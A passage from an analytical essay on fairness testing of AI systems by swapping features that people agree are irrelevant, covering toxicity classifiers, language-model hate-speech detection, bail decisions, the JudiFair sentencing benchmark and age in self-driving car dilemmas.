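The agreement rule leaves testers with a short list of swaps, and developers may train their systems on it. Experiments with older systems give some idea of how far the benefit spreads. Garg and colleagues began with a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. They retrained it to minimize

J + λ·|g(x) − g(x′)|,

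added up over the training comments. J is the usual penalty for wrong answers, g is the classifier's raw score, x′ is comment x with the group changed, and λ sets how heavily differences between the two count.

They did this with 35 identity words and measured the average difference in predicted toxicity between two versions of a harmless comment. With the heaviest penalty, the difference fell from 0.140 to 0.002 for those words, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for words they had left out of training.

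Dorner and colleagues used the same method with different sets of pairs and counted how often the two versions of a comment received the same verdict.

| Extra training | Same verdict on pairs from 50 identity words | Same verdict on style-transfer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| Pairs from 50 identity words | 98.3% | 86.3% |
| Style-transfer pairs | 95.3% | 95.4% |

Training on the 50 words removed 92% of the mismatches on pairs made with those words, but only 41% on the style-transfer pairs. Training on style-transfer pairs removed about 80% of the mismatches on both kinds of pair. The average of the classifier's accuracies on toxic and harmless comments fell only slightly, from 88.4% to 85.9%. A narrow core set can therefore reduce mismatches on features it doesn't contain, but a varied one would reduce them much more.

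Invariance can also spread to cases where it does harm. Garg and colleagues trained one version with the extra penalty only on harmless comments, to avoid asymmetric pairs. The difference on toxic comments shrank anyway, from 0.241 to 0.029, apparently because the classifier had learned to represent the identity words as near-synonyms. A developer who trains only on the core set may therefore also change how the system handles the contested items that the agreement rule left out. Garg and colleagues also examined 83 toxic comments that a version trained with the penalty on all comments had newly missed, and judged that 27 of them had an asymmetric counterpart. Dorner and colleagues used their BERT program to remove doubtful pairs before training, but this did not clearly help.

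These were small classifiers, and large language models may generalize differently. But researchers still train language models with word lists. The method in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) swaps gendered words and the words "black" and "white", except in phrases such as "White House" and "Black Friday". It doesn't change names or indirect hints about a person's group.

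### Women and immigrants in current models

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026), Wang and Song tested four current language models as hate-speech detectors. They used 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, and inserted each of seven groups into every template: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. All four models scored above 95% on the average of their accuracy on hateful comments and their accuracy on harmless ones.

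Changing only the group changed the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. These rates are higher than they would be for a single swap because each template had seven versions. Random noise would affect all groups about equally, but Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often.

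The models' explanations also differed. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, it either said the statement didn't target a group or called it personal dislike. When the same words were about another group, it recognized an attack on a protected group. Such explanations don't necessarily show what caused the verdict. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected trait didn't eliminate the gap.

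Researchers had reported the same weakness in 2021, in much older classifiers. This is further evidence that developers haven't fixed every fault involving features that people agree are irrelevant, even when the fault is well known.

Hy4 also missed hateful statements about immigrants more often, by 2.9 points, but some of those misses may not be errors. One template, filled in for immigrants, claims that letting any more of them into government will ruin the country. Hy4 classified this as political commentary on immigration policy. Many people would disagree, but the definition that Wang and Song added doesn't mention immigrants, and one model missed more hate against them when given that definition. A tester who follows the agreement rule would have to ask about immigrants separately, even though the template is the same.

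Controlling the wording can also remove most of an apparent bias. The models seemed to flag harmless comments about some groups too often, but most of the difference vanished when Wang and Song compared identical templates. That part of the difference came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. The test suite includes these slurs only for some groups, and the other groups have no equivalent word to swap in.

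### When the law lets the group count

Discrimination law gives these tests limited support because it protects the person a decision affects, such as a job applicant. When a moderator deletes a comment, that person is the commenter, but the swap changes the group the comment mentions. If a jurisdiction has no rule about how moderators should treat comments on different groups, its law doesn't establish that the group is irrelevant, and the agreement rule would have to leave out every pair in the survey.

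Laws against hateful speech may distinguish between groups. In England and Wales, the Public Order Act 1986 requires threatening words for the offense of stirring up religious hatred, but insulting words can be enough for stirring up racial hatred. Changing "Christians" to "Muslims" does not affect which offense applies, but changing "Muslims" to "Sikhs" can, because English courts also treat Sikhs as an ethnic group.

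Protected traits are sometimes relevant in hiring, too. American law allows an employer to insist on a particular sex, religion or national origin if the job genuinely requires it, as when a theater casts an actress in a female role, but makes no such exception for race. Sex can also matter in medicine. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care, swaps the patient's gender but leaves out pregnancy and conditions such as ovarian and prostate complaints. A doctor could ask for more exclusions, since sex affects the likelihood of many other illnesses.

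The easiest swaps to defend in comments replace one group with another from the same category, in an otherwise harmless sentence. Answers in the survey by Lerner and colleagues varied most when a pair crossed categories, for example by replacing Catholics with women. English law also treats some of those categories differently.

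## Personal history in bail decisions

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial usually knows much more about him than his sex, race or religion. The file may cover his job, schooling, friends and criminal record. Under the agreement rule, almost none of these details qualify for an invariance test, even though many people would dislike the idea of keeping someone in jail because of bad grades.

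### Ten kinds of information

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed Americans about COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a long questionnaire to estimate a defendant's risk of committing further crimes. They told respondents that judges in Broward County, Florida, had started using a program like this for bail decisions, then asked whether it was fair for the program to use each of ten kinds of information. Each kind came with a sample question, such as "What were your usual grades in high school?"

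The respondents were 196 Mechanical Turk workers and 380 people whom a survey firm recruited to match the US census. They answered on a seven-point scale, where 5 to 7 meant fair and 1 to 3 unfair. The table gives the Mechanical Turk workers' answers. Its last column shows whether Florida's bail statute names the same information, according to the Florida Senate's *Purpose of and criteria for bail determination* (2025).

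| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use | Named in Florida's bail statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% | Yes |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% | Yes |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% | No |
| Stability of job and living situation | 62% | 29% | Yes |
| Personality | 46% | 44% | No |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% | No |
| Safety of the neighborhood | 30% | 64% | No |
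| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% | No |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% | No |
| Education and behavior at school | 21% | 71% | No |

The workers agreed strongly about only two inputs, and they thought both were fair to use. An invariance test needs inputs that people agree should not be used, but only 71% of the workers objected to schooling, the most unpopular input. If the tester required 90% of them to reject an input, none would qualify.

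Three features would meet a two-thirds threshold: schooling, social life, and the criminal history of family and friends. The last barely qualifies, since 67% of 196 people is 131 or 132, and two-thirds requires 131. With a sample this small, each percentage could easily be off by six or seven points, so any of the three might fall short if the survey were repeated. The census-matched respondents agreed with one another even less than the online workers did.

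People can also call an input unfair for reasons other than irrelevance. In a pilot survey, people chose reasons for their ratings from a list, and relevance came up in 74% of responses. If that share also applied to the workers who rejected school records, only about 53% of all workers would have rejected them as irrelevant. This estimate is rough because the 74% covers favorable and unfavorable ratings of all ten inputs, but it suggests that no input might meet even the two-thirds threshold.

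### What bail law requires

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that discrimination law doesn't restrict using any of the ten inputs, because none directly records a trait such as race or gender. But bail law requires judges to consider some of them. In Florida, the court "shall consider" a defendant's employment history, financial resources, family ties and length of residence in the community. The federal list in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Release And Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings*, an archived manual for prosecutors, also includes character, community ties and past drug or alcohol abuse. A test that required a system to ignore a defendant's job would therefore penalize it for following the law.

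Neither list mentions school grades, but that doesn't make them legally irrelevant, because Florida's statute also requires judges to consider any other facts they find relevant. Unless case law settles the point, the law doesn't classify grades as relevant or irrelevant, so they stay out of the core set. In Florida, the law alone would exclude all ten inputs from the core set, whatever threshold the tester chose for the crowd.

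### Why people disagreed

To explain the ratings, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed eight properties that might make an input seem fair or unfair. They asked people to rate each input on all eight, again from 1 to 7. They then estimated how much one extra point on a property changed the odds that a person would call the input fair.

| Property | Example of a possible concern | Odds of "fair" multiplied by |
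|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the decision | Grades may have nothing to do with bail | 2.47 |
| Causes the person to breach bail | The current charge may not lead to another offense | 1.29 |
| Possible to assess reliably | People may lie about whether the hungry may steal | 1.27 |
| Under the person's control | Nobody chooses whether their parents get arrested | 1.18 |
| Results from belonging to a protected group | Race may affect whose friends get arrested | 1.03 (not significant) |
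| Private | Teenage drug use may be nobody else's business | 0.95 |
| Harms protected groups | Crime may be higher where minorities live | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Creates a vicious cycle | Jailing people for their friends' records gives more people such friends | 0.84 |

Relevance mattered by far the most to whether people called an input fair. Someone with a 21% chance of calling an input fair would have a 62% chance if they rated it two points more relevant and nothing else changed.

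A single formula based on ratings of the eight properties predicted the online workers' verdicts with 88% accuracy. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people mostly reason from these properties to a verdict in the same way, but disagree about which inputs have them. The formula's predictions were about as divided as the real verdicts. Because it weighs the properties identically for everyone, this division could only have come from differences in the ratings. People disagreed most about causes, such as whether a troubled social life leads someone to breach bail.

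The formula is right 88% of the time, while guessing the majority verdict for each input would be right about 72% of the time, so the formula removes a little over half of the remaining errors. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that facts could settle the dispute, but relevance, the strongest property, is not purely factual. Two people may agree on how well grades predict missed court dates and still disagree about whether a judge should consider them. A relevance rating can therefore contain the same moral disagreement that the formula was supposed to explain.

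### Could better evidence enlarge the core set?

If people accept or reject an input partly because of what they think it causes, research might lead them to agree. But they might agree that the input is relevant, which would keep it out of the test.

Schooling may be relevant to bail decisions. Bechtel, Lowenkamp and Holsinger, in *Identifying the Predictors of Pretrial Failure*, combined 13 American studies of people awaiting trial. They found that measures of "personal achievement" were significantly related to missing court but not to re-arrest. Petis (2023), in *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, lists education among the predictors from that analysis. Zettler and Martin, in *Technical Violations and Pretrial/Bond Outcomes*, cite two later studies in which less education was associated with pretrial failure. Under Florida's statute, bail is meant to get defendants to court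 and to protect the community, so a feature that predicts either missed court dates or re-arrest has some claim to relevance.

Employment looks more promising, since Bechtel and colleagues found no significant link between work and re-arrest, but that doesn't show that no link exists. Estimating a correlation to within 0.02 either way takes roughly 9,600 defendants, and small correlations matter here because the average across all the predictors of missing court was only 0.07. Even if a large enough study found no link, Florida judges would still have to consider employment until the legislature changed the statute.

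Experts who build risk tools from the same kinds of data also make different choices. Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment from an analysis of 750,000 cases. It uses nine factors, including age, current charge and criminal record, but not education, employment or drug use. U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Risk Assessment* describes a different tool, for officers in the federal courts, that does count educational attainment. Leaving a factor out of a tool doesn't mean that judges should ignore it, though, and APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* notes that judges typically see information about employment, housing and family alongside the score.

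The tester could hold the consequences fixed, as for utilitarians, without waiting for more evidence. Both versions of the file would give the same risks of missing court and of re-arrest, and would state that these risks already take schooling into account. People who disagree about what grades predict could then agree that the grades no longer matter. Nobody seems to have surveyed people about cases written this way. The test would also miss a fault that arises earlier, when a system uses grades to estimate the risks.

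### Politics and newer surveys

Whether people reject an input also depends on their politics. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) asked a similar question about eight items from real Florida records. Their revised version reports on 329 Americans surveyed in December 2021. The average fairness rating rose by about 0.24 points out of 7 with each step on a five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or roughly one point between the extremes. The gap was largest for juvenile records, at about 1.4 points for felonies and 1.6 for misdemeanors. People who had attended a bail hearing also rated the use of juvenile records less fair than others did.

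As with the online comments, the result therefore depends on whom the tester recruits. Liberals made up 51% of this sample but only about a third of the US population, but people with different political views ranked the eight items in almost the same order. A tester could use this ranking to decide what to investigate first, but it can't replace the threshold, because even the least popular item may be relevant.

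Race was at the bottom of that ranking, and a more recent survey suggests that it could pass even a 90% threshold. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) asked 234 American graduates which inputs a tool for predicting reoffending should use. Only 6% chose race, compared with 17.5% for sex, 35.5% for age and 91.5% for criminal history. These answers also don't show whether respondents rejected race because they thought it was irrelevant or because they thought using it was unfair. But Bechtel and colleagues found no significant relation between race and a combined measure of failure before trial, which gives some factual support to the claim that race is irrelevant.

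Age is much harder to defend as a feature to test. In the main experiment, participants saw pairs of defendants with similar records, one rated low-risk and the other high-risk, and judged whether the difference was fair. Of the 66 written comments that mentioned age, 41 used it to justify the difference, often arguing that a younger person has more years left to commit crimes. None of the 13 comments about race did this. The law also allows the use of age, and even sex, more readily than race. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites state regulations, including some in Pennsylvania and California, that explicitly allow such risk factors. A core set for bail might therefore contain race and the wording of the file, but nothing about the defendant's personal history.

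### Testing the criminal record instead

Fluri and colleagues found a way to test AI judgments using the features that nearly everyone considers relevant. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model OpenAI has since replaced, short descriptions of 1,560 real defendants from the COMPAS data. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, prior crimes and juvenile charges. The model could grant bail, deny it or remain undecided.

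For each defendant they wrote five versions with a worse record and five with a better one. They changed one or two of four things: the seriousness of the current charge, the number of prior crimes, the number of juvenile felony charges and the number of juvenile misdemeanor charges. If r′ is a worse record than r, the model's answers should satisfy

f(r′) ≤ f(r),

where denying bail counts as lowest, being undecided comes next, and granting bail is highest. In other words, a worse record must never improve the defendant's chances.

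With the temperature at zero, the model broke this rule for 78 defendants, or 5%. In most of these cases it moved to or from "undecided", and only ten were reversals between granting and denying bail. At a temperature of 0.5, it broke the rule for 21 defendants, with two reversals. The failure rate per comparison was lower than these rates per defendant, because each defendant involved ten comparisons.

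This test still needs relevance judgments, but they are easier to agree on. Liberals and conservatives disagree about whether juvenile felonies should affect bail decisions. People who think judges should ignore them would want the same decision with or without an extra juvenile felony, while people who think they matter would want the decision to stay the same or get harsher. Neither group would accept a system that grants bail because of the extra felony, so the test can check for that without settling whether juvenile records matter.

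The judgment about the current charge is less certain. Bechtel and colleagues found that defendants whose alleged offense involved a weapon were less likely to be re-arrested, so someone who cares only about risk might sometimes prefer to release the person with the more serious charge. Fluri and colleagues saw a similar problem with asking the model to predict reoffending, since an extra crime could conceivably lower the true risk. They asked about bail instead because they thought it was plainly unfair to release someone for having committed more crimes. The number of prior crimes is a better choice than the charge for a cautious tester, because people with more convictions failed more often before trial.

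When the sources agree on few irrelevant features, a tester can still check whether a system uses the relevant ones in the right direction. But that check doesn't show whether the system relies on something it should ignore. A system that decided every case by the defendant's sex would pass all 15,600 comparisons, because sex is the same in both versions.

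## Facts that Chinese legal experts exclude from sentencing

Judges must consider so much of a defendant's background under bail law that almost none of it was left to test. Chinese sentencing law leaves more to test. Hu and colleagues drew on it to build JudiFair, a benchmark that checks whether language models change a prison sentence for reasons outside the law. It covers 65 features, called labels. They did not use surveys or moral theories to exclude labels, so it is possible to see how many those two sources would remove.

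### Sixty-five labels and their exceptions

The list of labels builds on *LEEC* (2023), a collection of more than 15,000 Chinese criminal judgments. Legal experts chose what to record in it by consulting earlier research on the facts that affect sentences. Hu and colleagues took 13 of its labels, including the defendant's sex, ethnicity and education. They added others that judgments rarely record, such as sexual orientation and whether the court broadcast the trial online. Three annotators with Chinese master's degrees in law judged the labels separately, then discussed their disagreements and voted.

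Each label has at least two values, such as "no savings" and "savings of a million yuan". Combining the 161 values with 1,100 judgments produces 177,100 versions of cases. Of the 65 labels, 25 concern substance (the defendant, the victim or the crime) and 40 concern procedure, including the court, the judge, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer. Forty-nine of the labels describe a person and 16 do not.

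Hu and colleagues then excluded some cases for some labels. For the defendant's occupation and education, they left out crimes that officials commit in the course of their duties, such as bribery and embezzlement. For age, they left out defendants under 18 or over 75 and victims under 18 or over 60, since Chinese law gives weight to those ages. These exceptions kept cases such as theft, which dropping a whole label would have lost.

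However, they removed a crime only if the law *requires* judges to consider the label. The agreement rule would leave out facts that judges may consider or that the law never mentions, but JudiFair keeps them. The research behind the labels also showed that certain facts do influence sentences, not that they shouldn't. A label's inclusion in JudiFair is therefore weaker evidence of irrelevance than the agreement rule requires.

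### Comparing a case with itself

The prompt tells the model to act as a judge and give a sentence in months. It also states that any sentencing factor the case doesn't mention, such as remorse or surrender, doesn't exist. This gives the model less reason to assume, for example, that a female defendant has small children.

One of the three measures Hu and colleagues use is inconsistency, the share of judgments in which changing a label changes the model's answer, averaged over the labels. It is a flip rate that counts even a one-month difference in the sentence.

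Bias means that the changes tend to go in one direction. To measure it, Hu and colleagues fit a regression for each label, which amounts to

ln(Yᵢᵥ + 1) = βᵢ + αᵥ + εᵢᵥ.

Here Yᵢᵥ is the number of months the model gives in version v of case i, and εᵢᵥ is random error. The constant βᵢ accounts for everything that the versions of case i share, such as the crime and the damage. The coefficient αᵥ is the average effect of giving the label value v instead of its reference value. For the model GLM 4, α is −0.055 when the defendant has no savings instead of a million yuan. Since e^−0.055 is about 0.946, the poorer defendant gets a sentence about 5% shorter, or three months less on a five-year term.

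Imbalanced inaccuracy is a difference between groups in how far the model's sentences are from the human judge's. In a hypothetical example from Hu and colleagues, the judge gives everyone 150 months, and the model gives men 100 and women 200. The model is biased but equally inaccurate for both sexes. This measure also depends on the judgment that the label is irrelevant, because the human judge saw only one version of each case and the same sentence is used to grade the altered version.

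### What the models did

Hu and colleagues tested 16 models released between January 2024 and January 2025, 15 of them at a temperature of 0. Inconsistency ranged from 7.5% for GLM 4 Flash to 58.8% for LFM 40B, with a median of 17.3%. At a temperature of 1, it ranged from 27.8% to 83.7%. Much of that increase must be due to chance, and Hu and colleagues do not report how much chance contributes at a temperature of 0.

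The results on bias are more informative, because random changes tend to cancel out. Hu and colleagues count a label as biased if at least one of its values has a significant effect at the 10% level. About nine of the 65 labels would qualify by chance. That is more than 10% of them because 25 labels have more than one alternative value, and so more than one chance of a significant effect. The models averaged 26 biased labels, ranging from 12 for LFM 40B to 39 for Phi 4. Chance could plausibly explain the number only for LFM 40B.

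On average, 39% of substance labels and 40% of procedure labels were biased. In the itemized results for eleven models, about 45% of demographic labels (those that describe a person) were biased, compared with 37% of the others. Part of this gap arises because demographic labels more often have several alternative values.

With so many cases, even small effects can be statistically significant, and most were below 10%. For comparison, the models' sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months. JudiFair varies no legally relevant facts, so it doesn't show whether 5% is large beside the effect of, say, a prior conviction. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) makes that kind of comparison for a different system, which predicts what happens in court cases. Changing the number of prior cases moved its predicted probabilities by an average of 0.32 percentage points, compared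 with 0.17 for the defendant's age and less for race.

Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones had more biased labels. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models learn unfair patterns along with accurate ones. Noise could also explain some of this, since a model that answers erratically will be less accurate and its biases will be harder to detect. LFM 40B had the largest average error and the fewest biased labels.

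### Ten labels under the full rule

*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) praises JudiFair's detail but notes that it covers only Chinese law. That coverage is enough for auditing a Chinese court. The table below adds two other legal systems, existing surveys and the four moral theories to show which verdicts hold more widely. It is an original illustration, not a published result, and a real panel might decide some entries differently. The crowd's threshold is 80%, and the last two columns assume that both versions have the same consequences and evidence.

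| Label | US federal or English law | Surveys | Moral theories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's ethnicity | Irrelevant | 94% would not use race | Irrelevant | Core set |
| Defendant's sex | Irrelevant | 82.5% would not use it | Irrelevant | Core set |
| Defendant's age (18 to 74) | Relevant in England | 64.5% would not use it | Disputed | Contested |
| Defendant's education | Relevant in England | 71% object, but for bail | Disputed | Contested |
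| Defendant's savings | Relevant in England | No verdict found | Disputed | Contested |
| Victim's age (18 to 59) | No verdict found | No verdict found | Disputed | Contested |
| Level of the court | Relevant in England | No verdict found | Irrelevant | Contested |
| Time of the crime (9 a.m. or 3 p.m.) | No verdict found | No verdict found | Irrelevant | Undecided |
| Appointed or private lawyer | No verdict found | No verdict found | Irrelevant | Undecided |
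| Judge's savings | No verdict found | No verdict found | Irrelevant | Undecided |

Only ethnicity and sex are irrelevant according to every source, and only on a generous reading of the evidence. The percentages for race, sex and age come from Nguyen and colleagues' survey of American graduates, which was about predicting reoffending, not sentencing, and didn't separate irrelevance from unfairness. Race in America is also a rough stand-in for the difference between Han Chinese and ethnic minorities.

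American guidance on which traits are irrelevant to sentencing used to be clearer. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2011 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2011) called race, sex, national origin, creed, religion and socioeconomic status "not relevant in the determination of a sentence". According to its *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the Commission has since removed its policy statements on specific personal characteristics, though it intended no change in outcomes. A statute still requires the Commission to keep the guidelines neutral on race and sex, but that requirement does not bind sentencing judges. The Constitution separately limits how judges may use either trait.

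The Sentencing Council, which writes the guidelines for judges in England and Wales, lists experience of discrimination among the disadvantages that may affect a sentence. That experience is distinct from ethnicity, and JudiFair's instruction that unmentioned factors don't exist should stop a model from assuming that a defendant has experienced discrimination. A utilitarian would still want both versions of a case to state the same risk of reoffending, and JudiFair's don't.

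The same English list includes low educational attainment and poverty. In the US, by contrast, Congress told the Commission that education is generally an inappropriate reason for recommending prison or a longer term, although judges may still consider it. On savings, the two systems explicitly conflicted until 2025, when the Commission removed its statement that socioeconomic status was not relevant. The moral theories also differ. If the consequences are the same, an act utilitarian ignores a thief's poverty, while a virtue ethicist may think that need makes the theft less blameworthy.

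English guidelines also treat "age and/or lack of maturity" as a mitigating factor, and the Sentencing Council's *Aggravating and mitigating factors in sentencing guidelines and their expanded explanations* discusses guidance on young adults. But people who think a 20-year-old deserves leniency may agree that it makes no difference whether a burglar is 35 or 50. A tester might therefore keep the age label by leaving out the young and the old, as Hu and colleagues kept the occupation label by leaving out bribery.

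A victim's age can matter in sentencing because English courts treat targeting a vulnerable person as an aggravating factor. Between 18 and 59, age alone rarely makes a person vulnerable. But a younger homicide victim loses more years of life, which a contractualist could count as a stronger complaint. Many people also give weight to age in life-and-death choices.

In China, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, higher courts typically handle the more serious cases. In England, magistrates can impose only short prison terms, while the Crown Court can impose sentences up to the legal maximum. A sensible reader might therefore take a higher court's involvement as evidence that the crime was serious, unless both versions of the case rule this out.

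Nobody seems to have asked the public about the three undecided labels, and the law gives only indirect guidance. US judges must avoid "unwarranted" disparities between defendants with similar records and conduct. That suggests the lawyer's pay arrangement and the judge's savings shouldn't matter, but the rule doesn't define "unwarranted". The time of day is harder to classify, because judges must consider the circumstances of the offense. Someone who sets fire to a restaurant at 3 p.m. probably endangers more people than someone who does so at 9 a.m. A tester could exclude arson cases and keep the time-of-day label for tax fraud.

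### Which faults the smaller test would find

The next table shows how many of the eleven models with itemized results have a significant bias on each label. For three of these models, the itemized results list four or five more procedure labels than the summary does, so the counts for courts, judges and lawyers may be slightly too high.

| Label | Result under the rule | Models with a bias | Direction |
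|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the court | Contested | 10 | Longer sentences in higher courts |
| Defendant's sex | Core set | 8 | Longer for women in 5, shorter in 3 |
| Defendant's savings | Contested | 8 | Shorter for the penniless in 7, longer in 1 |
| Judge's savings | Undecided | 8 | Longer from a penniless judge in 6, shorter in 2 |
| Defendant's ethnicity | Core set | 7 | Shorter for minorities in 5, longer in 2 |
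| Defendant's age | Contested | 3 | Longer for older defendants |
| Time of the crime | Undecided | 3 | Shorter for afternoon crimes |
| Defendant's education | Contested | 1 | Longer for the less educated |
| Victim's age | Contested | 1 | Longer for older victims |
| Appointed or private lawyer | Undecided | 1 | Shorter with an appointed lawyer |

In each of the last three rows, only one model in eleven shows a bias. That is about what chance would produce, so these rows are not evidence of bias. The other rows contain 47 biases, of which 15 concern sex or ethnicity. A test of only the core set would miss the other 32.

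Testing only sex and ethnicity would still catch most of the models, since nine of the eleven have a bias on one or both. About three would appear to have one by chance. A regulator who only wants to know whether a model has some fault of this kind would therefore lose little by testing these two labels instead of ten, but a developer who wants to repair the model would lose much more. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3 would pass, although Llama's sentences were up to 9.5% longer in a high court than in a primary court, and Mistral's were about 5% shorter for defendants without savings.

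The test would also reveal an error in Hu and colleagues' summary. They write that models influenced by a defendant's sex generally treat women more leniently, as human judges do, but their regression tables show longer sentences for women in five of the eight models. The same five models gave minorities shorter sentences. The direction of the bias remains uncertain because this could be a real pattern or a coding slip, but the models fail the test either way.

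The judge's savings are the most troubling omission. With LFM 7B, sentences were 40% shorter when the judge had no savings, and hardly anyone would defend that effect. The strict rule excludes this label only because nobody has surveyed the public about it. One inexpensive survey could probably fill the gap, and could also cover lawyers and the time of the crime.

A survey wouldn't settle the dispute about the defendant's savings. Seven models gave penniless defendants shorter sentences, which English guidelines may allow, so an English lawyer might call it a false alarm if a test counted this as an error. Testing only features that every source calls irrelevant prevents that. But LFM 7B gave penniless defendants sentences about 8% longer. A tester could catch this with the one-way check that Fluri and colleagues used for bail, requiring only that poverty never lengthen a sentence. Both sides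 of the dispute could accept that requirement.

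## Age in unavoidable car accidents

In sentencing, a tester could still treat age as irrelevant by leaving out young and old defendants. This doesn't work when a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit either a child or a pensioner, because the dispute is about the difference between young and old. Most people given this choice in experiments spare the child, while a German statute forbids the car to choose by age.

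### Forty million forced choices

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that showed visitors an accident with two possible outcomes. The car could stay on course and kill one group, or swerve and kill another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, and had no third option. The site opened in June 2016 and collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

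Visitors judged accidents in sets of 13, and two accidents in each set compared ages. In those two, the groups were equal in number and matched by sex, so one group might be a boy and a woman and the other a man and an elderly woman. The site randomized which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Averaging over these details isolates the effect of age.

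The younger group was 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than the older one, an effect of 0.49. Since every choice spared exactly one group, the younger group survived about three times in four. The preference for sparing the young was among the three strongest, along with the preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their preferences. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a Southern cluster made up mainly of Latin America, France and places with French influence. But when they divided users by age, sex, income, education, politics or religion, every group favored the young, including the older users. The users were mostly men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college, but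 reweighting the American answers to match the US population didn't reverse the preference.

The cartoon-like drawings on the website don't explain the result either. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) gave 178 people, mostly German students, similar choices as text or in virtual reality, sometimes with little more than a second to decide. Across formats, participants spared children about 90% of the time and the elderly about 10%, but like the website's users, they had to choose whom to spare.

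### What German law did with age

In 2017, an ethics commission that included lawyers and philosophers, appointed by the German transport ministry, published rules for automated driving. Rule 9 strictly prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features, including age. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that the rule conflicted with their results. They predicted a strong backlash if a car sacrificed children, but did not argue that policymakers must follow public opinion.

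Germany's act on autonomous driving, which took effect in July 2021, made part of Rule 9 law. A self-driving car must have an accident-avoidance system that reduces harm and puts human life above other interests. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The act leaves out Rule 9's ban on offsetting victims, so it doesn't settle whether a car may kill one person to save several.

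Under the convention for reading bans, German law therefore treats age as irrelevant in these accidents. The commission could also count as an expert panel, but it may have judged age unfair to use rather than irrelevant. Someone can believe that a child's death is the greater loss and still not want a manufacturer to act on that belief.

A tester in a country without such a statute may find no legal answer on whether age is relevant. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life without discrimination, but its list of forbidden grounds doesn't name age, covering it only by implication under "other status". If the courts haven't settled the question, that is enough to keep age out of the core set.

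### Three ways to compare two deaths

The moral case for sparing the young has two main versions. One is that the car should save the person with the most expected years of life left, because that person would lose the most by dying. A healthy ten-year-old can expect about 70 more years and a healthy 80-year-old about nine. Health economists often compare treatments by the years of life they add, so an expert panel that included some of them might not agree with the German commission.

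The fair innings argument, which the philosopher John Harris described in the 1980s in connection with scarce medical treatment, looks at how much life a person has already had. Everyone has a claim to a reasonable span, say 70 years, and somebody who dies before then has missed out on something that an 80-year-old has enjoyed. One simple version measures the strength of a person's claim as

max(0, 70 − age).

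A ten-year-old's claim is then 60, and an 80-year-old's is zero. In other versions, everyone below the line has an equal claim, so a 20-year-old has no priority over a 40-year-old.

Those who appeal to equal dignity reject both calculations. They hold that each person has the same right not to be killed, and that this right doesn't weaken with age. An 80-year-old with nine years left and a child with 70 would each lose all the time they have.

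| Who is in danger | Counting life-years | Fair innings | Equal dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy 10-year-old and a healthy 80-year-old | Save the child | Save the child | No preference |
| A healthy 75-year-old and a healthy 85-year-old | Save the 75-year-old | No preference | No preference |
| A 10-year-old and an 80-year-old, each with eight years to live | No preference | Save the child | No preference |

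Holding consequences fixed made a defendant's sex irrelevant for utilitarians, but the last row shows why it doesn't make the moral theories agree about age. If both people have eight years left, someone who counts life-years has to call age irrelevant, provided that the deaths would affect other people equally. A supporter of fair innings still wants to save the child, who has had only ten years, and contractualists could accept the child's complaint as reasonable. A Kantian will probably say that equal dignity makes age irrelevant. Because the theories disagree however the tester writes the case, age fails the agreement rule.

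### How the question changes the crowd's verdict

The Moral Machine's result looks like a clear verdict from the crowd that age is relevant, but it doesn't show how many people think so. Suppose that in a share q of the choices the visitor ignored age, and so spared the younger group half the time, while in the rest the visitor always spared it. The younger group then survives with probability

q/2 + (1 − q),

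which equals 0.745 when q is 0.51. The result is therefore compatible with age having played no part in half of the choices. It is also compatible with every visitor caring about age but sometimes caring more about something else, such as who was crossing legally.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 2,352 people in the US and Britain. They randomly assigned about half of the participants to choose between killing children to save the elderly and killing the elderly to save children. The others could also answer that the car should treat both equally. They also asked about sex: 87.7% of people saved women when they had to choose, but 97.9% preferred equal treatment when that was an option. A forced choice can therefore produce a strong preference based on a feature that almost nobody wants the car to use.

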